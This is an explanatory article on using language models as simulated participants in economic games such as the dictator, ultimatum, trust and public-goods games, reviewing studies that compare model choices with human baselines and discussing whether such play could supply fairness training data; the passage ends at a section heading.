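# Language models as simulated subjects in economic games, and whether their play can serve as training data

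## Which games are used, and how does a language model become a subject in them?

Economic games are laboratory experiments in which people make choices that determine how much money they and others receive. Experimental economists use them to measure how far people depart from self-interest, by testing whether they share with a stranger, reject a stingy offer, or pay into a common pot when they could benefit from other people's contributions without making their own. The rules fit into a few sentences, and laboratories have run the same few games so often that many human results now exist.

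Since about 2022, researchers have been giving the same instructions to large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model prompted to choose as a participant would is a simulated subject, and the distribution of people's choices in the same game under comparable rules is the human baseline. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the economist John Horton justified the practice by arguing that economists could experiment on such models much as they reason about idealised rational agents. If simulated subjects' choices were close enough to the human baseline, they could also serve as examples of fair and cooperative conduct for training other AI systems.

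### Four games and what people do in them

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives 100 tokens and decides how many, x, to give to a second player, who has no say. The dictator ends with 100 − x and the recipient with x, so a dictator who wants only money gives nothing. Most people give something. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of the dictator experiments published until then found that 64% did. The typical gift is 20 to 30% of the tokens, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 language models in 38 games.

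Experimenters have run the dictator game under three different protocols. In the standard protocol, half of the participants are dictators; in another, everybody gives and receives at once; in a third, everybody decides, but the experimenter carries out only half of the decisions. Grech et al. sorted Engel's treatments by protocol and found that giving depends on the protocol. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann, who confirmed Engel's results except that giving drops significantly when the dictator may also take money from the other player. A simulated dictator therefore needs a baseline from people who played under the same protocol with the same options.

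In the ultimatum game, the second player can veto the split. The proposer offers x out of 100 tokens. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 100 − x and the responder gets x; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who counts on this offers one token. People offer about 40% on average, a figure Affonso takes from a meta-analysis of 37 studies. Some proposers want a fair split, but a selfish proposer who expects people to reject low offers will also offer far more than one token. A high offer alone is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model cares about fairness. Comparing these offers with those in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, gives a rough idea of how much of the 40% is generosity.

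In the trust game, an investor starts with 10 tokens and sends s of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back any amount r between zero and 3s. The investor finishes with 10 − s + r and the trustee with 3s − r. A trustee who maximises money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, which leaves the pair with a total of 10 tokens instead of a possible 30. In the meta-analysis that Affonso cites, investors send about half their tokens and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those averages, an investor who sends 5 tokens gets back 5.55, so the investor roughly breaks even and the trustee receives nearly all of the gain.

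The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold 10 tokens each, and each decides how many, c, to put into a common account. With a marginal per capita return of 0.5, one of the values in Affonso's set of games, every token in the account pays half a token to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. A player's payoff is then 10 − c + 0.5C, where C is the group's total contribution. Players get back only half of each token they contribute, so the money-maximising contribution is zero, although each contributed token creates two for the group. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 25 and leaves them with 15 each. People contribute 37.7% of their tokens on average, another meta-analytic figure from Affonso.

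Human choices in these games cluster around several values, so the average is a poor predictor of what any particular person does. In the dictator game, more than a third of players keep everything, and a second cluster splits equally. Public-goods experiments regularly find both free riders and full contributors. A simulated subject that always gave 25 tokens out of 100 would match the human mean in the dictator game but play like almost none of the people who have played it.

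When the same people play a public-goods game for several rounds, contributions typically start at around half of the endowment and fall from round to round. Cooperation also tends to fall in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20%. First-round and tenth-round play therefore need separate baselines.

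### One simulated session

To simulate players in the dictator game, a researcher first writes the instructions as ordinary text: there are two players, you hold 100 tokens, the other player must accept what you give, reply with a number. Affonso's prompts contain a block of rules, a history of earlier rounds and a final question about the player's choice. They describe payoffs in sentences rather than in a matrix. Where a game offers two options, the software labels them with neutral letters such as J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect". It also shuffles the letters and their order, so that researchers don't mistake a bias toward a particular word or the first option for strategy.

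The researcher may add a persona, a description of a person for the model to imitate. In a much expanded revision of Horton's paper, under the same title, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) put a one-sentence persona before the game, such as "You only care about fairness between players." In another experiment, the sentence gives a political outlook, from socialist to libertarian. Without a persona, the model answers in the way its training has made most likely.

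Researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its next word. At temperature zero the model always outputs the most probable continuation, so a hundred runs give the same answer. At higher temperatures the answers vary more. Affonso uses a temperature of 1.0 throughout, as do Horton and colleagues in their allocation games.

The researcher then sends the prompt a hundred times. The model keeps no memory of earlier calls unless the software adds them to the prompt. Horton and colleagues point out that, without this memory, one simulated subject can go through every version of an experiment, whereas human participants would soon notice what the experimenter had changed. In a repeated game, the software has to add the earlier rounds to the prompt. Affonso's prompts included the full record of previous rounds and the total number of rounds.

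A hundred answers from one model are a hundred draws from its output distribution. More draws estimate that distribution more precisely but add no new participants. Horton acknowledged in 2023 that the sample size could look like one "no matter what", but argued that different prompts can induce different agents, much as an experimenter hands participants cards with different production costs. Between-subject variation, meaning differences between people rather than inconsistency in one person's answers, must then come largely from the personas a researcher writes.

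Finally, a script extracts the chosen number or letter from each reply, since models answer in free text and often add an explanation. This mostly works. In one batch of 2,400 planned answers about the fairness of price increases, with prompts in ten languages, Horton and colleagues ended up with 2,397 observations. The researcher then compares the simulated distribution of answers with the human baseline. Nobody pays the model, and the 100 tokens exist only in the prompt, which is one reason to doubt that a simulated gift is comparable to one that costs the giver money.

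### Base, aligned and reasoning models

In these games, "a language model" can mean three different things. One is a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. Given the rules of the dictator game, it continues the document, perhaps with a choice, or perhaps with more instructions or an exam question. To get a choice, a researcher has to write a text that a choice would naturally follow.

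Developers turn a base model into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions and match human preferences. They may show it written examples of good answers, and they usually also adjust it using people's ratings of its outputs. Nearly every chat assistant is an aligned model. A reasoning model has had further training to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Affonso allowed reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens of output per reply, against 4,096 for the others (a token here is a word or part of one). The higher limit leaves ample room in an economic game to work out the money-maximising move before giving a number.

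In the first main stage of training, a language model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If 36% of the dictators in a body of text kept everything, the model should ideally predict a 36% chance that the next one will. The second stage trains the model on people's ratings, which favours highly rated answers whether or not their frequencies match how often people make those choices. An aligned model, which has been through both stages, can therefore be easier to question than a model that has been through only the first, but less representative of human behaviour.

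The ratings reach the model through a reward model, which is trained on choices or judgements to score outputs and whose scores are then used to train another model. In the usual arrangement, as Horton and colleagues describe it, people rate responses, for example from 1 to 10, and the reward model learns to predict the rating from the prompt and the response. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted ratings. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, but its scores can only be as good as its training data, and data on fairness and cooperation are expensive. A developer who wanted the scores to reflect how people treat one another when money is at stake would have to recruit and pay participants to make choices across many payoffs, roles and populations. Horton ran all the experiments in his 2023 paper in minutes, for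 about $50. If simulated subjects played as people do, a developer could produce fairness data for any payoff table in an afternoon, though turning choices into rewards raises other problems.

### Homo silicus

Economists have long worked with an imaginary subject, *Homo economicus*. They give it resources, information and preferences, then deduce how it will behave. Horton proposed using a language model in the same way, as a *Homo silicus*, but simulating its behaviour instead of deducing it. His reasons were that developers design these models to respond to prompts as a person would, and that the training text is full of people working out what to buy, how to bargain and what wage to ask for. The 2026 revision adds that the models have also largely absorbed the published findings of social science.

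Economists tend to distrust what people say about their own behaviour, and a language model learns from what people have written. Horton replied that much of this text is candid and includes people explaining how they really approach a deal. His father, for example, runs a construction company and has found it useful to read upside down, because the other side often has its lowest acceptable price written on a sheet of paper on the table. It is therefore plausible that the text contains information about real motives, but only a comparison with human choices can show whether a model gives that information its proper weight when it chooses between two sums.

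He also rejected the idea that a model returns something like an average of its training text. He argued that a model trained on millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1 would spread its answers over the whole range rather than keep answering 0.5. This is right about the first stage of training, but his own results are harder to reconcile with it. He found that the models lacked the natural variation in human preferences unless he wrote the differences into the prompt.

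Horton compared simulation to economic theory, which economists use to find out what might be worth testing. He did not offer simulated choices as evidence about people, and wrote that the results would still need empirical confirmation. Horton and colleagues take the same position in the revision. They recommend simulation for piloting experiments, trying out wordings and generating hypotheses, and say that anyone who wants unbiased estimates of human behaviour needs at least some human data. The revision is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts the code for their simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic, which developed one of the models they test.

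Their experiment most relevant to fairness replicates Charness and Rabin (2002), in which people chose between two fixed allocations. In one choice, person B can take 600 and leave person A 400, or take 300 and leave A 700. In another, B receives 400 either way and decides whether A gets 400 or 750; 31% of participants chose 400. In a third, B can give up 200 to stop A from receiving 800, and no participant did so.

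Horton gave these choices to four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, first without a persona and then with an instruction to care only about fairness, the total payoff, or its own payoff. Only the most capable version, text-davinci-003, changed its choices to suit the preference. The smaller ones mostly picked the same option whatever preference they were given. Without a preference, text-davinci-003 chose the allocation with the larger total payoff.

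The revision repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, each playing every game 100 times per persona. With a preference in the prompt, all four follow it almost perfectly. The exceptions are Llama and DeepSeek, which fail to destroy both payoffs in the spiteful game when told to care only about equality, even though zero each is the equal outcome. Without a preference, Llama leans towards selfishness and the other three towards the larger total. None of them resembles the human participants, even though the original paper is almost certainly in their training text.

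A model that plays fairly after being told "You only care about fairness between players" is following instructions, so its choices don't show how much people care about fairness. Horton and colleagues therefore looked for the mixture of the three personas that best reproduces human choices. For each model, they computed the share of "Left" choices that each persona made in six games, then found the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimise the squared distance between the mixture's shares and the human ones. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% total-payoff agents, 10% fairness agents and 53% selfish agents. For the other three models, the weight on fairness agents was zero. The mixture that best fits human choices may thus contain no fairness-minded agents, which is a problem for anyone hoping to extract a preference for fairness from such a sample.

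They then tried the mixtures on games they had not used for fitting. In these games, person A either accepts a fixed allocation or lets person B choose between two others. The mean squared error against the human shares fell from 0.182 for models without personas to 0.094 for the mixtures. Taking square roots, the typical miss fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31.

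## How is closeness to human play measured?

Horton and colleagues scored their mixtures by the gap between simulated and human choice shares. Other researchers use other yardsticks, so the claim that a model "plays like people" can mean several things. Roughly from weakest to strongest, it can mean that:

- a change in the rules moves the model's choices in the same direction as people's
- its average choice is about right
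- its choices spread out as people's do
- it responds to other players as people do
- it predicts what particular people chose

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers validate simulated subjects and found that many papers combine several checks.

### Direction and size of an effect

Most experiments test whether changing one condition changes how people play. For example, people offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game. A model passes the weakest test if its ultimatum offers are also higher than its dictator gifts, whatever the amounts, so a model that offered 90 tokens when the other player could refuse and 80 when they couldn't would pass.

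Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran a test of this kind on 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. Participants in these experiments read a short invented scenario and answer questions about it. According to Tsinghua University, where the three work, they first considered simulating questionnaires but chose scenarios because respondents need no personal experience of a made-up situation.

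One study gave scenarios from earlier human experiments to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with as many simulated subjects in each condition as the original experiment had participants. It counted a main effect, the overall influence of one factor, as reproduced if the simulated result was significant and in the same direction as a significant human result. GPT-4 reproduced 72.7% of main effects, DeepSeek 76.2% and Claude 80.6%. The rates were lower for interactions, where the influence of one factor depends on another, at 45.7% for GPT-4 and a little over 60% for the other two.

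When people showed no significant main effect, GPT-4 still produced one in 67.8% of cases, Claude in 79.5% and DeepSeek in 82.8%. Over all main effects, 80.6% of GPT-4's results were significant, against 73.4% of the human ones, which implies that GPT-4 found an effect, in either direction, in about 85% of the cases where people showed one. Since it also found one in 68% of the cases where people didn't, a significant effect in GPT-4's results is only weak evidence of an effect in people.

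A null result in a human study can also mean that the sample was too small. Cui and colleagues say that the models may show real but faint effects because they don't get tired or distracted, but could also produce false positives. GPT-4's standard deviations were 45% smaller than the human ones, but less noise can't be the whole explanation, because its differences between conditions were also 147% larger. Cui and colleagues left out experiments with group interaction, so their percentages don't apply directly to bargaining or public goods games.

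Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, did include games, and they score direction and size separately. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, rebuilds 12 published experiments, including dictator, ultimatum and trust games. It scores only hypotheses that later, independent human studies supported, 45 in all, and one of these is that ultimatum offers exceed dictator gifts. For each statistical test, they estimate the probability that the effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human results (h) and once from the simulated ones (a). The score is the probability that the two agree:

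agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Suppose a positive effect is 95% likely and no effect 5% likely based on the human results, while the simulated results give probabilities of 20% and 80%. The agreement is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23. The measure of agreement on effect size is 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the mean squared difference between simulated and human effect sizes and V is the average value expected for that squared difference if the two were unrelated. The score is 1 for exact agreement and 0 for no relation.

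They tested ten models, several of them small (such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano), with four ways of describing the participant. In half of the comparisons where people showed an effect, the simulated subjects showed none or the opposite one. This is much worse than in Cui and colleagues' study, although the experiments and models differ. Even where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. GPT-5 Nano, when instructed to act as a human participant, had the best score for effect size, 0.292.

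### Averages

A small or noisy sample can fail to show a real difference between two averages. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, therefore uses equivalence tests, which count a match only if the data show that the model's average lies within a set margin of the human average. In a ten-round public-goods game with four simulated players, first-round contributions matched the human average within the margin for 8 of 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), but by the end of the game no model's contributions did.

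### A Turing test for single choices

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to economic games in *A Turing Test*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024 as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. Its results are now dated, since the two main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (called ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 in the paper).

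The human baseline covered 88,595 players from more than 50 countries, mostly college and high-school students, who played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The chatbots played eight roles in six games: dictator, both sides of the ultimatum and trust games, public goods, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and a risk game in which players open boxes for money but lose everything if one contains a bomb. Each chatbot played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

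One test compares a random choice from the chatbot's sessions with a random choice from the human players to see which is more common among humans. The chatbot wins if its choice is more common, loses if it is rarer, and ties if both are equally common. When two random humans are compared this way, each wins 39.5% of the time on average across the roles. ChatGPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons and lost 31.3%, while ChatGPT-3 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%.

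ChatGPT-4 did better than a random human in five of the eight roles, and ChatGPT-3 in two. ChatGPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds while 54.9% of people defected. It also did badly as the investor in the trust game, because it usually sent half of the money, whereas people tend towards one extreme or the other.

ChatGPT-4 offered exactly half every time, both as dictator and as ultimatum proposer. Half is the most common human offer in the ultimatum game, so as proposer it won 66.1% of comparisons and tied the other 33.9%. In the dictator game, the equal split is not the most common human choice, but always giving half still won 45.6% of comparisons and lost 33.9%.

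Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot that always gives the most common human answer wins or ties every time, whereas real people vary and so lose some comparisons. They add that the chatbot would always lose if the judge also knew how it plays. They kept to the simpler test because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge.

They also point out that the chatbot's variation all comes from one subject, while the human data mostly contain one choice per person. A single person might be just as repetitive if asked 30 times. This is a fair defence of ChatGPT-4 as a plausible individual, but not as a sample of people. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study similarly described the chatbots' preferences as much narrower than the human distribution and named policymaking among the tasks where that matters.

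ChatGPT-4 offered half in both the ultimatum and dictator games, so it would fail the direction test comparing the two, even though it beat a random human in both roles. ChatGPT-3 lost overall but did offer more when the other player could refuse. The ranking of tests from weak to strong is therefore only approximate, because a model can pass a more demanding test while failing an easier one.

Mei and colleagues also estimated what each player appeared to be maximising. They assumed that a player values an outcome at

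b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

so that b = 1 is pure selfishness and b = 0.5 means caring only about the total. For each b, they computed the best result a player could expect against human partners and how far the actual choices fell short of it. The shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at 0.6 for people. The two numbers are close, but the formula fitted people worst, and the estimates varied by game, reaching pure selfishness in the ultimatum game. At b = 0.5 it also can't distinguish a generous dictator from a stingy one, because every division of 100 tokens is worth 50.

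### Whole distributions

Suppose ten people play the dictator game with 100 tokens and give 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 50, 50 and 50. Their average gift is 26. One simulated subject always gives 50 and another always gives 26.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which choices must shift to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between values paired in order from lowest to highest. For the subject that always gives 50, the gaps are 50, 50, 50, 40, 30, 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 24 tokens. For the subject that always gives 26, the gaps average 20 tokens.

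The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, across all amounts, between the share of people and the share of simulated subjects who give that amount or less. Six of the ten people give 30 or less, and the subject that always gives 50 never does, so its distance is 0.6. The distance does not measure how far apart the choices are in tokens, so a subject that always gave 31 or always gave 49 would also score 0.6.

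The table adds a third simulated subject, which gives 0 half the time and 50 the other half. "Wins", "ties" and "losses" are results of the Turing test.

| Player | Average gift | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wasserstein distance | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random one of the ten people | 26 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives 50 | 50 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 24 | 0.6 |
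| Always gives 26 | 26 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0 or 50, equally often | 25 | 45% | 35% | 20% | 5 | 0.2 |

Always giving 50 gets the best Turing test result but the worst distances. Always giving 26 matches the human average exactly but loses every comparison, because none of the ten people gave 26. The subject that alternates between keeping everything and splitting equally is by far the closest to the ten people, but it does worse on the Turing test than always giving 50. No constant answer can get closer than 20 tokens to this group.

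The same conflict appears with real models. In a follow-up by the same group, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 answers per game from each of five leading chatbots, in the versions available in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B had the best Turing result, winning 46.4% of its comparisons. But its Wasserstein distance from the human players was 22.28, the second largest of the five after GPT-4o's 24.02. Mistral Large 2 was the closest, at 20.46. Llama and Mistral were only 4.45 apart, so they were much closer to each other than either was to the human players.

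Xie and colleagues also tested older and smaller versions, 17 in all. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that had lost the original Turing test as ChatGPT-3, came closest to the human distribution. They attribute this to its relatively varied choices, but add that no chatbot came near to reproducing the human distribution. A later version of GPT-4 gave more concentrated answers than older ones in every game except the bomb game. When a model's choices are meant to replace a sample of people, distance from the human distribution is a more relevant score than win rate, because a model can get a high win rate by repeating one popular answer.

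### Responses to other players

Two groups can make the same choices equally often and still follow different rules. In a repeated game, one player may cooperate at random half the time while another copies its partner's previous move. To tell them apart, a researcher has to control what the partner does.

Mei and colleagues compared how chatbots and people respond to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When the other player defected in the first round, every ChatGPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defection in the second, as did most people. But in later rounds, the chatbots often returned to cooperation even when the other player continued to defect.

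Rejection rates in the ultimatum game depend on the offers responders receive, so the offers need to be controlled. People reject about 16% of offers in the meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf uses as a baseline. If copies of one model play both roles and the proposers always offer half, the responders may reject nothing, and the games won't show how they would treat a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave responders a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer, which shows where a model begins to accept, if it does.

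Bin Tareaf then repeated the schedule with one rule changed: a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most money should now reject any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, set its threshold where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. The overall rejection rate doesn't distinguish these cases. R1-Distill completed only part of the experiments, so there is less data for its success than for the other models' failures.

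### Particular people

The most demanding test is to predict what a given person chose. Hullman and colleagues describe two large attempts. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and gave a language model each person's interview. They then had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and compared its answers with that person's own. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers surveyed them again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's agreement with themselves. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the score is 85%. Park and colleagues report an average score of 85%, and Toubia and colleagues, using a similar method, report 88% for behavioural economics experiments. Bin Tareaf notes that Park and colleagues' model did worse in interactive economic games,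 where accuracy would matter most for data on fairness and cooperation.

People also carry their preferences from one game to the next, and Xie and colleagues checked how consistent chatbots were across games. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly as the dictator but offered the other player $90 or more as the proposer in the ultimatum game. By their measure, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less consistent than the human players, even though the human figure pools thousands of different people.

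Accuracy shares the Turing test's weakness of favouring the popular answer. For the ten people above, guessing 50 every time is right for four of them. Drawing each guess at random from the group's true distribution reproduces the group perfectly, but is right only 28% of the time on average. A high accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always guessing the most common choice.

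Binz and colleagues avoided this problem with Centaur, a language model that they trained further on data from psychology experiments. They scored it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made, so lower scores are better. A model that assigns probability 1 to everyone giving 50 gets an infinite score if even one person gives 0. A model that predicts only the group's true frequencies gets a finite score, and improving on that score requires information about the individual. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants held out of the training data, and then on entire held-out experiments, where it couldn't rely on training data from other people facing the same choice.

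## How do language models divide money in dictator and ultimatum games?

The first simulations of the ultimatum game tested responders. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first released in 2022) had five OpenAI models accept or reject offers of $0 to $10 out of $10. The researchers varied the players' names instead of writing personas. They combined 500 American surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, with "Mr." and "Ms." to form 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. The prompt described the game in the third person and ended just before the decision, with words such as "Ms. Huang decides to". The researchers took the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them to add up to one, which avoided repeated sampling.

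Only the largest model, text-davinci-002, reacted to the size of the offer much as people do. It almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models' acceptance rates barely changed with the offer. Two accepted almost everything, one rejected almost everything, and one accepted $0 about 60% of the time. The players' names also affected whether offers were accepted. With text-davinci-002, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Human experiments have found gender differences too, but not consistently, so a gap this large may reflect stereotypes in the training text more than how people bargain.

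Aher and colleagues thought the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the classic experiments. The researchers wrote new variants of the other three experiments in their paper but used the standard ultimatum game, so the good match between the models' play and human play may partly reflect recall of published results.

Later studies also had models make offers and name the smallest amount they would accept. Some models give half whatever the circumstances, some offer more than half, and some accept almost anything. All three patterns differ from human play, though each can look like fairness.

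### The equal split as a fixed answer

ChatGPT-4 split the money equally both as dictator and as ultimatum proposer, and some of its successors do too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 valid answers per role from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared them with those of the MobLab players in Mei and colleagues' study. As dictator, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 every time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen all gave more than people on average, but as ultimatum proposers only Qwen offered significantly more. A model that always splits equally gives far more than the average person as dictator but offers only a little more as proposer.

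Llama 3.1 8B varied its answers more but was also generous by default. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it gave away 46.4% of the money as dictator under a neutral prompt, compared with an average of about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% with a generous persona and 22.1% with a selfish one. The neutral result was therefore close to the generous one, and the selfish persona came closer to the human average than the neutral prompt did.

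The equal split can also depend on who receives the money. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or an AI. Their regressions imply that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that reasoning model) offers people about half at every stake. When it advises a person bargaining with an AI, it recommends offering about 10%. When it plays for itself against an AI, it offers about half of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000, so equal division seems to be its rule for dealing with humans.

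### Offers with and without a veto

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tests whether ten models offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, as people do. The design comes from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, who had villagers in northeast India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version. They also told the model in each prompt that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees, and they queried each model 150 times in every condition.

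The people in the original experiment offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure. Andersen and colleagues had written the instructions to draw out low offers so they could see how responders would react. They explained in the instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The models received the same advice, so 19% is the right baseline for this study but not for ultimatum games in general.

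The table shows the average share each model gave the other player across the four stakes that people also faced, calculated from the means that Polachek and colleagues report. The table uses their model names, but the identifiers in their appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
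| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

Only the first five models offer more when the other player can refuse. GPT-4 gives half of the money to a recipient who can't refuse, but offers less than a quarter to one who can reject the offer and leave it with nothing. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. The wording may also contribute, because the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument that a low offer is safe than the dictator instructions do. A model that simply followed the more persuasive text would also offer less in the ultimatum game. Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game, so it isn't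 known how people would respond to the dictator version.

Sonnet 4.5's gifts in the dictator game show how arbitrary a model's fixed answers can be. It gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers at each of these stakes. At 20,000 rupees its gifts averaged 35%. It is hard to think of a motive that would make someone less generous with 2,000 or 20,000 rupees but not with 200,000.

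People offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, but they went from 6% to zero, well below what people offered. Most of the other models' offers rose and fell. For example, Opus 4.1 offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, four of the six models became less generous as the stakes rose, GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma 3 became more generous. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim about how language models respond to stakes.

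DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, most often offered a single rupee. Its written reasoning shows that it has learned findings from the research. One published example includes the finding that people often reject offers below 20%, along with a remark that the instructions push towards the minimum, and switches between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees before settling on 5. The other models were also sensitive to the instructions. The prompt began by telling the model to answer as if it were human, yet repeating this at the end raised Kimi K1.5's estimated offer by about 30 percentage points.

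### Offers above half

Some models offer the other player more than they keep. The next table shows the offer and the minimum acceptable share for each of Araujo and Uhlig's models, averaged over all stakes and types of player.

| Model | Average offer | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33% | 16% |
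| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish a rational mode, in which the proposer keeps nearly everything, a human-like mode with roughly equal splits, and an "altruistic" mode with offers well above half. One model can show more than one mode. Llama 3.3 70B's mean offer of 44% looks human, but it is an average of very different offers. In one of their regressions, its estimated offer from a $10 pot is about 92% when it plays for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advises a person playing against an AI.

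*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that people tend to find offers this high, above half the money, inappropriate because they are unfair to the proposer.

Araujo and Uhlig asked each model to explain its choice. Most explanations for very high offers describe rejection as the main risk and a larger offer as a way to reduce it. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, to make a payoff above zero as likely as possible while "not leaving myself completely destitute". Other explanations misuse terms from game theory, for instance by recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game played once. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the seemingly altruistic offers to this risk of rejection.

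If models make high offers to avoid rejection, "altruistic" is the wrong word, but the offers are still higher than they need to be. People almost always accept half, so raising an offer from 50% to 90% gives up most of the proposer's money and barely reduces the risk of rejection. Llama 3.3 70B would accept about 10% on average. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of the amount it chooses. Several models still talk about fairness after a change of stake or opponent has moved them away from an equal split.

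To put a price on these choices, they compare what a proposer earns with the most it could have earned. They assume that a human responder rejects anything below 25% and that an AI responder applies the minimum that the same model named in that role. With $100 and a human responder, the best offer is $25, which leaves the proposer $75. The share of the payoff forgone is then

(75 − actual earnings) / 75

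A proposer who offers $50 forgoes a third of the possible payoff, and one who offers $90 forgoes 87%. A proposer who offers $5 gets nothing, because the responder refuses.

By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B loses about 96% when it plays for itself, whoever the responder is. Losses are generally larger when the responder is human. Araujo and Uhlig suggest this may be because training a model to be a polite assistant has made it too generous, but the measure can't show this by itself, since it also penalises offers that are too low. When advising one person in a bargain with another, Gemma 3 loses 100% and GPT-5 mini about 92%, because both recommend offers below the assumed 25%, as if people would accept as little as *Homo economicus*.

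### Generous proposers who accept almost anything

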